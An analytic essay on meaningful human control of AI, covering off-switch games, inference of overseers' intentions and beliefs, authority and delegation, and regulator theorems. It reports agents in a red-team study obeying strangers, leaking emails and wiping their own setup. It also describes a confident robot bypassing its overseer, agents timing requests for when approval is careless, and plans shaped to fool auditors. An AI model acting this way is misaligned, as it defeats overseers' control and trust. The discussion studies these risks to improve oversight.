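An overseer's intentions may rest on a mistake. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) therefore distinguishes motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is a state of mind, which on one influential account consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. She has a motivating reason to take it, but no normative reason if it isn't going to rain.

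This distinction is independent of the one between proximal and distal reasons. The driver may be wrong that this is her exit or that an early night will help her career. In either case, she has a motivating reason without the matching normative one.

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition should require systems to follow normative reasons, although most work on meaningful human control has described it in terms of intentions and plans. He draws on the theory of responsibility on which the condition is modelled, which is supposed to explain why someone with an irresistible addiction does not control her drug use. She readily acts on her cravings, which are motivating reasons, but cannot act on her good reasons to stop. Control therefore cannot consist in responding to motivating reasons.

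This reading seems to change the conclusion in some cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allowed that a commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack may have the weapon under meaningful human control. A weapon that carries out the order responds to the commander's motivating reasons but not to the strong reasons against the attack, so on Veluwenkamp's reading it would fail the tracking condition. The commander could still be responsible, because Veluwenkamp's preferred solution uses tracing alone to determine who is responsible. He favours this solution because many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a moral reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If they are right, no set of reasons belongs to the operator rather than the designer, and knowing which reasons a system tracks does not reveal who is responsible for it.

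A(H) needs more than a single entry for "what she wants". The system may need to represent the overseer's instruction, the purpose behind it, and whether the beliefs that connect the two are true. If she is wrong about the facts, the system can often just tell her. Disagreements about what matters are harder, because a system that replaced her values with better ones might act well but would probably no longer be under her control.

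### Inferring intentions from behaviour

People can rarely write down everything they want, so researchers have tried to build machines that infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning, in a definition by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, starts from measurements of someone's behaviour over time and determines which reward function that person is optimising. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and higher numbers mean that the person likes the result more. The method works roughly as follows:

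1. Describe the situations the person can be in, the actions available and where each action leads.
2. Record what the person does.
3. Assume that she chooses the best actions for her reward function, perhaps with some random slips.
4. Find the reward functions that would make the recorded behaviour the best choice.
5. Use a further rule to pick one, because many reward functions usually fit.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to align a robot with a person. First, a robot that watches people in the morning may learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn that they want coffee. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the person's reward. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as she would alone. Someone teaching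 a robot to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, even though that is an inefficient way to make a cup.

Their alternative is a game in which the person and the robot cooperate. The game starts with a randomly selected situation and a randomly selected value of θ, a parameter that describes the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. In each round, both see the current situation, choose an action and observe what the other did. Both are rewarded according to the person's preferences, so the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning. There is always a best pair of strategies in which the robot's choices depend only on the current situation and the probabilities it assigns to the values of θ. Those probabilities are a simple, explicit A(H).

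One of their examples, with some numbers added, shows why teaching helps. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, or 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which raises her total from 47.84 to 51.

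Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve these games that also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational. But the robot still needs a model of how she turns her preferences into actions, and it cannot get that model from her behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this by splitting behaviour into two hidden parts. One is the reward function, R. The other is the planner, p, which turns a reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. The machine observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both. Suppose an overseer always halts a delivery drone when it approaches a crowd. At least four explanations fit:

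- She wants to protect the crowd and plans sensibly.
- She wants to endanger the crowd, but always plans as badly as possible.
- She wants nothing at all and would act this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants only to perform each action that she in fact performs.

These explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so watching her for longer will not show which is correct. The proof even assumes that the machine can already predict everything she would do. Without further assumptions, the machine cannot rule out a reward function on which its own policy does at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

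Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The last two explanations are among the simplest, because they add almost nothing to a description of what she does. The second is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses both her goal and her planning. A realistic account of a person's preferences and biases is probably more complex than the empty explanations. This part of the argument depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

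The result leaves open that machines can learn what people want, but they need some assumptions about people that observation cannot supply. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share such assumptions. Asking the overseer what she wants also requires an assumption, because speech is behaviour too, but it may be only the modest one that she usually means what she says.

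### What the overseer has seen, believes and is attending to

An overseer's instruction depends on what she believes as well as what she wants, so a system that is wrong about her beliefs can misread it. If she says "carry on" while an alarm is sounding, for example, she may have decided to proceed despite the alarm, or she may not have noticed it.

A system can't reliably infer what its overseer knows from what it has displayed. If a system on the USS Vincennes had assumed that the crew knew everything on their screens, it would have had no reason to warn them that the airliner was climbing. A person can also see a message without believing it, or believe it and then stop paying attention to the situation it describes.

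*Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites existing systems that infer what a person knows about her surroundings, how she perceives risk, what she is paying attention to, or how she understands the AI system itself. The last of these is a second-order model, A(H(A)). Wang and colleagues also held 13 design sessions in which 26 people from the American AI industry worked on scenarios where a product misread its user. They concluded from these sessions that systems that make such inferences should take account of the social context, follow changes from moment to moment and adapt to individual differences.

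Ordinary personalisation is not designed to follow such changes, since it predicts lasting preferences from data such as past purchases. A generally careful overseer may still have missed the warning that matters now. The sessions are evidence of what practitioners think these systems would need, not of how reliably the systems can read people. Better inference may also require more surveillance. Wang and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people reacted strongly against home devices that continuously watch, listen and record.

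A more basic test for language models is whether they can separate what a user believes from what is true. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and truth. In some of them, a user states a belief and asks whether she holds it. The answer is yes even if the belief is false, but models often corrected the belief instead of confirming that she held it. GPT-4o scored 98.2% when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models in the study averaged 95% on false beliefs attributed to a third person, but 62.6% on the user's own false beliefs.

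Those models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The distinction still matters for oversight. Suppose an overseer wrongly believes that a backup has finished and tells an agent to delete the original files. The agent needs to represent the state of the backup to see the danger, and her false belief to see that she probably doesn't want what she asked for.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews attempts to give machines this ability and finds that most researchers doubt that language models have it. In one study it cites, models failed after trivial changes to standard tasks. Newer models may well pass the altered tasks, but existing tests mostly overlook how mental states change over time. A model could get a perfect score and still miss that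 its overseer stopped reading its reports an hour ago.

A system may also need to represent what other people know and what they are entitled to learn. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. One agent said it would reply "silently via email only" while posting in a public channel. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but sent the number unredacted when the same person asked for the whole email.

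### Who may instruct the system, on what and until when

Authority is the standing to instruct, overrule or stop a system on a given matter. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, each agent had an owner, but the agents carried out most requests from other people that didn't look harmful, including running commands and moving files for people with no connection to the owner. After a researcher told one agent that time was running out, it gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. In a separate test, the same agent agreed to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner and, with that person's approval, wiped its own email setup to protect it. The secret remained in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand.

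Shapira and colleagues argue that this happened because the agents had no "stakeholder model", meaning a coherent representation of whom they served, who else their actions affected and what they owed to each. By default, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively. A language model also receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Any line naming the owner is part of that text, and the model cannot verify it.

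The agents sometimes refused to comply. One ignored more than 14 variations of a fake administrator command, and another would not alter stored emails though it had the technical means. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. Their setup was early and unreliable, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

In one case, two agents did the right thing for poor reasons. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their real owner, whose accounts an impostor had taken over. Both agents refused to cooperate. But they checked his story by asking whoever controlled the account he said was stolen, and an impostor would also have told them that all was well. They also rejected every other form of proof he offered, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have regained control of the agents.

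To represent authority properly, a system needs to record what its owner has authorised as well as who the owner is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes a "mandate", a record of what an agent may do for someone, including its goals, scope, duration, tolerance for risk and other constraints. The person creates the mandate by authorising the agent and can revoke it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) adds that permission should be specific to a task, so that permission to do one job in a user's account does not let an agent act freely there.

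A system can know exactly what its overseer wants and still lack permission to do it. For example, an agent might correctly infer that its owner wants an invoice paid when she has authorised it only to read her invoices. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states that "alignment is not a substitute for authorization" and proposes that information an agent comes across should never give it authority. Under this principle, an email stating that the owner has approved a payment may be useful evidence, but it does not permit the agent to pay.

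Permission can also end. According to *Delegation Rights*, revoking it should invalidate the agent's credentials and stop any pending automated actions. This gets complicated when several people share an agent. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that keeps access to a shared agent open as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. Under this scheme, if two managers have each authorised a colleague to use an agent, the colleague keeps access if only one of them withdraws permission.

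Agents that pass work to other agents need further limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that an agent should pass on only the permissions the smaller task requires. An agent may be able and allowed to do a task but not know enough to judge which other agents to trust with it, and may then need a third party's approval. Human agency law already defines when a delegate oversteps. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of an agent that also collects training data for its model's provider while working for a user.

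These are proposals about design and law, not evidence that such systems work. Several of them keep the record of authority in software around the language model, and that software checks the model's actions before they take effect. This has an advantage over relying on the model's judgement, because an urgent-sounding request does not change what a permissions database allows. The model still needs some representation of the limits, or it will plan actions that the software blocks and be unable to tell its overseer what it lacks permission to do.

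### Ability, authority and responsibility

A person can have authority over a system without being able to use that authority well. Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study cooperation between people and machines, proposed that people should have authority only over what they are able to control, and be responsible only for what they have the authority to control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt this rule. A later chapter by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relates ability, authority and responsibility directly to meaningful human control.

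Ability here includes skill, information, tools and time. If a car warns its driver only at the last second, she has full authority to steer but very little ability to avoid a crash. A manager who merely signs off on an algorithm's hiring recommendations has final authority but may no longer have the ability to assess candidates. Holding either fully responsible for a bad outcome would break the rule. Both people and AI agents can have ability and authority, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reserve responsibility for people.

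A system can help to maintain this balance only if it represents ability and authority separately. If it used a single score for how far to follow each person, a low score for a tired supervisor could mean either that she needs a break or that she has no right to give orders. If her ability has dropped, the system can alert her, give her more time or move to a safe fallback state. If she has no authority, it should refer the matter to someone who does.

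### The off-switch game

A system might instead defer to people's corrections because it is uncertain what they want and expects them to know better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this idea with a simple model. A robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether a particular action would be good for her. It can act immediately without consulting her, propose the action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off.

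Let U be the action's value to the human, and let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action of that value. Being switched off has a value of 0. The robot's incentive to defer is the expected value of deferring minus that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

If the human is perfectly rational, she allows every good action and blocks every bad one, so Δ is never negative. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch, even if it is almost certain that the action is good.

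Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the overseer judges correctly 70% of the time in either case. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability 0.6, the expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot defers, it gains 10 when the action is good and the overseer allows it, and loses 20 when the action is bad and she allows it. The expected value of deferring is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8, so deferring is better. If the probability is 0.9 instead, acting is better, with an expected value of 7 compared with 5.7 for deferring.

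| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act immediately | Defer to the overseer | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.7 | 0 |

With these numbers, the robot switches itself off if its probability is below about 0.46, defers between 0.46 and 0.82, and bypasses the overseer above 0.82. At a probability of 0.9, it would defer only to someone who judged correctly more than about 82% of the time.

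Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. They assume that the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′(U) is how sharply the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer if it is uncertain and she is discerning. It has less reason if it is confident and she often overrules it. If the robot is completely certain of U, deferring is optimal only when she is perfectly rational.

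Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

Later work extends the model, which still depends on the human's competence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, consider several kinds of limited rationality and find that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI system's incentive to accept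 oversight comes from learned rewards rather than built-in uncertainty, so its deference depends on those rewards being right.

In the original game, the human's decision to press the switch is evidence about whether the action is good, and strong enough contrary evidence can outweigh it. When the robot's probability that the action is good rises from 0.6 to 0.9, it switches from deferring to the human to bypassing her. Her role, her duty to supervise and her right to stop the robot have not changed, but the game does not represent them because it treats her only as a more or less reliable judge of the action.

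An AI system therefore has to represent authority separately from competence. If a person with authority over the matter tells the robot to stop, it should stop, whatever it estimates the action to be worth. In the example, if the robot's probability of 0.9 is accurate, deferring loses 1.3 points per decision compared with acting. But if the robot is overconfident and such actions are good only 60% of the time, bypassing her loses 2 points per decision, while deferring gains 1.8. Deferring is better whenever the true figure is below about 82%. People most need a working off switch when the robot is overconfident, and the robot may be unable to tell that it is.

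Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer an apparent counterexample, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But the toddler never had authority over the car, and the adults responsible for the journey can settle that before it starts. An adult supervisor with a poor record, however, keeps her authority until someone entitled to withdraw it does so. Flemisch's rule gives her employer a reason to retrain her or reassign the job. In the meantime, a system that rates her judgement as unreliable can show her more evidence or request a review from a second authorised person, while leaving the switch working.

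## Whether control requires an AI system to model its overseers

One could match each condition of meaningful human control with one direction of representation. Tracing would then require the human model of the AI, H(A), and tracking would require the AI model of the human, A(H). Anyone who accepted both conditions would have to accept that control requires both models.

Tracing largely does require a human model of the AI, H(A), because somebody has to understand what the system can do, and that understanding is almost by definition an H(A). But the model can be crude. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the outcome. She understands the coin well enough to be responsible, although she cannot predict a single toss. Tracing also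 requires her to understand her own moral position, which is not part of a model of the AI.

Tracking differs from A(H), the AI system's model of humans, because it requires the system to respond to facts about the world as well as to people's reasons. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a British naval defence system in the Falklands War classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because Britain's allies used Exocets, although Argentina had fired this one. The system was wrong about who had launched the missile, so a better model of its commanders, who wanted to stop enemy missiles, would not have helped.

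### From tracking to representation

There is still a reasonable argument that tracking requires an A(H), at least for AI agents with open-ended tasks:

1. A system is under meaningful human control only if it tracks the relevant human reasons.
2. A system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different.
3. In an open-ended setting, a system can pass this test only if it carries information about those reasons and uses it to choose its actions.
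4. So in an open-ended setting, meaningful human control requires an AI model of the human.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about open-ended settings. An example from *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* shows what makes the claim appealing. An agent handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, dozens of times an hour, for collaborators, students and journalists. Suppose the right response depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the message and her wishes. There are then 1,024 possible situations, and with twenty such facts there are over a million. Nobody could write a separate rule for each. If she changes her mind about one thing, such as how much to tell journalists, the agent should also change what it does in every situation this affects. An agent that manages this presumably has some internal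 representation of what she wants.

However, information about reasons is not always information about a person. If Veluwenkamp is right that systems should track normative reasons, many of the reasons they should track are facts about the world. For example, a weapon could respond to the presence of children near a target by using a model of the street, without having a model of its commander.

This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because some normative reasons are facts about the overseer, such as that she didn't agree to something, missed a warning, or lost her authority yesterday. Veluwenkamp also discusses philosophers who think that normative reasons always depend on a person's motivations, or in some versions on what that person would want under ideal conditions. On that view, a system could hardly track the overseer's reasons without representing something about her, though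 what it represents might not be what she wants now.

### Covariation without a model

Simple devices can pass the test of behaving differently when people's reasons differ. Many trains have a dead man's pedal, which applies the brakes unless the driver holds it down. If she collapses and releases it, there is a strong reason to stop the train, and the train stops. The pedal's position varies with her condition as the mercury level in a thermometer varies with temperature.

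Whether the pedal models the driver depends on what counts as a model. If it is enough that the pedal's position carries information about her and determines whether the train brakes, then the pedal is a model. The argument then succeeds, but it shows only that the system must be connected to its overseer in some useful way. If a model must be able to predict what she would want in a situation nobody had foreseen, then the pedal is not one, and a train can respond to her collapse without a model of her.

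People can also build reasons into a system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot safely deal with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane. The car would not need to represent why cyclists matter, because the planners would have accounted for their safety by building the lane. They also think a self-driving car should obey all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. Aircraft software already blocks commands that would take the plane outside safe limits, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose extending this idea to other AI systems.

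These arrangements can pass the test because the system under control includes people and institutions as well as software. If legislators had different reasons, they would write different rules, and cars would drive differently. This response takes months or years instead of milliseconds, but that is fast enough for the many reasons that do not change during a car journey, such as society's view of how much a cyclist's life matters.

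The replies fail in several kinds of setting. In one, a simple signal stops matching the reason behind it. In the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, the driver had a heart attack and the weight of his legs kept the pedal down, so the train did not brake, and seven people died. The pedal tracked weight rather than whether the driver was alert. Like the classifier that relied on snow, it gave the right answer only while the two went together.

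Another case is when the relevant reasons belong to one person and change quickly. No law or designer can settle in advance whether the group leader still wants to meet a particular journalist this afternoon. Rules also conflict with each other or don't cover situations that nobody foresaw. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the moral boundaries of a system's domain will stay blurred, so people must decide when the system should depart from them.

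Managers can work around these problems when they delegate to people. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, employees absorb an organisation's purposes through training and experience, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. An AI agent has no such history, and talking to it may not change its underlying dispositions. The paper therefore proposes that the overseer write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work, containing rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must refer a matter to her. Afterwards, she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

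This proposal is sensible, but it mostly shifts the A(H) into the written agenda rather than removing it. The agenda is information about her reasons, and the agent still has to work out how it applies to a message she didn't anticipate. The agent could refer all the hard cases to her, but it would need some idea of what she cares about to recognise them. The agenda's main advantage is that people can read and correct it, which is much harder to do with what the agent has learned about her.

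The claim about open-ended settings is therefore plausible where reasons are personal, changeable and hard to anticipate, but false for a train with a fixed route and a good alarm.

### The good regulator theorem

A well-known result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication, might seem to settle this question for every setting. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that control requires modelling in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes good, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower.

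Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome, which S and R together determine. The states occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy:

entropy of Z = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy of the outcome is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. Its action R is then a function of the system's state S, written R = h(S), and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

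To prove this, suppose that in some state the best regulator's actions sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. In that state, it could instead always produce whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall. This would make the outcome probabilities more uneven and lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not the best. So in each state, all the actions the best regulator might take must lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random would only add complexity, so the simplest of the best regulators always picks the same one.

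*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. In one of them, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between an action that leads to the usual outcome and one that doesn't. The unusual outcome then occurs one time in six, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes the first action instead, the entropy falls to zero.

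Conant and Ashby admitted that some equally successful regulators are not models, and called those "unnecessarily complex". The standard criticism is that even the simplest successful regulators are not models in any ordinary sense. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) observes that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to infer, and a regulator that just copied the state would count as a model. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would also count, because a constant function is still a function. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would score very well on it.

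If the human is the regulator and the AI is the system, the theorem requires only that the human's actions depend on the system's state in a fixed way, which is less than an H(A). The person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on, the earlier example of empty control, meets that requirement.

The theorem is even harder to apply to the AI as servant. If the AI regulates the overseer, its job is to keep her in some state, such as approving of the AI, which sounds more like manipulation than service. If it regulates the outcome of a task, it should not aim for low entropy, because tracking requires the outcome to change when her reasons change. One can fix this by letting Z record only whether the outcome fits her reasons, and requiring that it does. The theorem then implies that the AI's actions should depend on her reasons in a fixed way. This only restates the tracking condition,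 and it leaves open whether anything in the AI models her.

In Wentworth's own, better version, the regulator receives some information, must decide what to keep, and later receives more information that determines which problem it faces. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally and stores as little as possible, and that the later problems are varied enough for any difference in what it should believe to matter in at least one of them. Wentworth proves that the stored information must then be equivalent to the correct probabilities for the state of the system, given what the regulator has seen.

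This result is the best mathematical support for the claim about open-ended settings. An agent that talks to its overseer and might later face any task has to retain whatever it learned about her that could matter. If its only possible task were to book the cheapest train, it could forget the whole conversation. But real agents don't act optimally or store as little as possible, so the result describes an ideal that they may approach.

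*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops these extra conditions and changes what it means to have a model. It proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as it receives input. These beliefs can be trivial. The theorem covers a doorstop, since it holds a door open, but a doorstop has only one state, so its "beliefs" never change. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, who chooses to interpret the device as having them. People may do so too readily. In one driving study, a fixed controller seemed to understand drivers. The fact that one can describe a well-behaved AI system as having a model of its overseer is therefore uninformative, unless the beliefs in that description change with what the system learns about her.

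### General agents and world models

More recently, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can pursue many goals well enough must have learned a model of its environment that can predict the results of its actions. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of what happens after each action in a given state never change.

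Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with probability p. The agent gets an either-or goal: press the lever many times and have the door open at most k times, or press it as often and have the door open more than k times. Its opening move commits it to one of these. A competent agent chooses the likelier one, so if someone repeats the question with different values of k, the point where its choice switches reveals p. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then

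error in p ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 if the agent can handle 101 steps, and about 0.024 if it can handle 1,001. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error also fell as agents learned to pursue longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

The AI as servant receives its goal from outside. The theorem does not require the agent to represent who set the goal, why, or whether that person was entitled to set it. An agent that obeyed anyone who typed in a goal could satisfy every assumption of the theorem.

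The overseer appears only as part of the environment. Suppose an agent needs her approval for each payment, and she approves 60% of its requests in the morning but 95% late on a Friday. A sufficiently capable agent with long-term goals would have to contain rough estimates of these rates. It would then have an A(H), but one that might cover only how likely she is to approve a request at a given time, and not her reasons for refusing. The same estimates would help it time its requests for when she is least careful. Real overseers also learn and change their minds, which violates the assumption of fixed probabilities.

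Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything, as long as δ is below one half. The extended theorem still defines goals by what happens in the world, although its agents seem closer to a system that cannot see into its overseer's mind. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes can be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations. An agent trained to get high ratings observes the ratings but not whether the overseer is satisfied, so the theorem does not show that it has learned what satisfies her.

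The theorem gives more support to H(A). If the overseer is the agent and the AI is her environment, then an overseer who could reliably steer the AI through many long tasks would need to have the information required to predict it. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. Similarly, an official who approves one recommendation at a time may be able to make each choice competently without knowing where a hundred approvals will lead. Both comparisons are loose, because AI systems change with updates and no overseer performs as consistently as the theorem assumes.

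Richens and colleagues add that an agent may not use the model encoded in its choices to plan. Given the theorem, capable agents working among people will probably acquire some model of those people, whether or not control requires one.

### The case for AI without human models

Some AI safety researchers see a danger in AI systems that model people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant asked for more work on advanced AI that does without such models, alongside work that relies on them. Their main worry was that human models make it harder to check an AI system's work. They imagine auditors inspecting an AI system's plans for public transport in a new city. If the system has no model of people, the auditors' approval is good evidence that a plan works. If it models what people approve of, the plan may look good to the auditors without being good.

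This could matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all plans are good, and auditors approve 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. An approved plan then has an 82% chance of being good. If the system shapes its bad plans so that auditors approve 80% of them, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% for a plan that hasn't been audited.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that a detailed enough simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally, and that a system built to predict people, who pursue goals, might end up containing processes that pursue goals of their own.

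The audit argument is strong against models of what overseers find convincing, but much weaker against a record of who may give instructions or a sensor that detects whether a driver is awake, since neither helps much to make a bad plan look good. Designers can also try to keep any model of the auditors' judgement away from the part of the system that makes plans, and auditors can use tests that don't depend on how a plan looks, such as running it in a separate traffic simulation.

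Others have proposed systems that hardly represent minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "behaviorist genie", an advanced AI that understands material objects and technology but may not model minds in detail. Evan Hubinger's *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020) includes "STEM AI", which would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not rule out such systems, because an agent whose environment consists only of molecules needs to model only molecules.

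People could keep control of a system like this by choosing its problems, checking its answers and deciding what to do with them. Tracking would then depend mostly on these overseers, so their H(A) would have to be correspondingly good. For a tool that designs proteins, this seems better than giving the tool a model of its users.

It works less well for an assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language. Such an assistant has to work out what people mean, and it learns to do this from text full of people's beliefs and motives, so its designers may be unable to prevent it from forming a model of people. A system that doesn't represent what its overseer has missed also can't warn her. In the earlier example of the unfinished backup, an agent that knew nothing about the overseer's mistaken belief would either delete the files or refuse without being able to explain her mistake.

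### The cost to privacy

An AI system needs data about its overseers to model them. To tell whether a driver is watching the road, a car may need a camera pointed at her face. To estimate what an analyst has understood, a system might record what she reads, how long she spends on it and where she hesitates. Many overseers are employees who cannot easily refuse such monitoring, and their employers could use the records against them. Monitoring meant to support human control could then worsen the moral crumple zone problem. After an accident, a log showing that an operator looked away for two seconds would make her easy to blame, even if the organisation had given her an impossible job.

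The best reply is that some parts of an A(H) require much less watching than others. A system can represent authority with a list of permissions, without surveillance. An overseer can tell the system many of her intentions. Even monitoring attention does not always require a camera. Some trains have a device that regularly prompts the driver to press a button and brakes if the driver does not respond.

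When a system needs a camera, it usually needs only a conclusion, such as "not looking at the road", rather than the footage. A 2019 EU regulation on vehicle safety takes this approach to systems that warn distracted drivers. It forbids these systems to record continuously, keep more data than they need, or give third parties access to the data, and it requires that the data be deleted immediately after processing.

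Watching an overseer can reveal misunderstandings that asking her would miss, because she usually doesn't know she has misunderstood and will sincerely report that all is well. An agent about to delete files can often expose the mistake by asking a specific question, such as whether she has seen that the backup is still running. In a car at motorway speed there is no time for questions, so the case for watching the overseer with a camera is much stronger there than in an office.

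## How the two models help and undermine each other

An overseer learns what a system is like mainly by watching its behavior, which depends partly on its model of her. The system learns about her from what she says and does, which depends partly on her model of the system. So H(A), the human's model of the AI, and A(H), the AI's model of the human, each affect the evidence on which the other is based. This sometimes improves both models, but an error in one can also spread to the other, and a more accurate A(H) can even make H(A) worse.

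### Legible and predictable motion

Robotics has the most precise account of how an AI system's model of a person can help that person understand the system. For example, when a robot and a person are clearing two objects that stand close together on a table, the person needs to know early which one the robot is reaching for, so that she can take the other. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects when she already knows the goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

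If there is only one plausible goal, the same motion can both match what people expect and reveal the goal. With two objects side by side, these properties conflict. People expect the hand to go straight to its target, but for much of the way a straight reach for one object looks like a straight reach for the other. A hand that first swings out to the side, away from the wrong object, takes an odd path but reveals its goal almost at once.

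Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn both properties into scores. Let C be whatever cost the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The predictability of a path is exp(−C), so cheaper paths are more predictable. For legibility, the robot has to estimate what the observer would infer at each moment. For each possible goal G, let D(G) be the detour: the cost of the motion so far, plus the cheapest way to reach G from here, minus the cheapest way to reach G from the start. Then

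P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−D(G))

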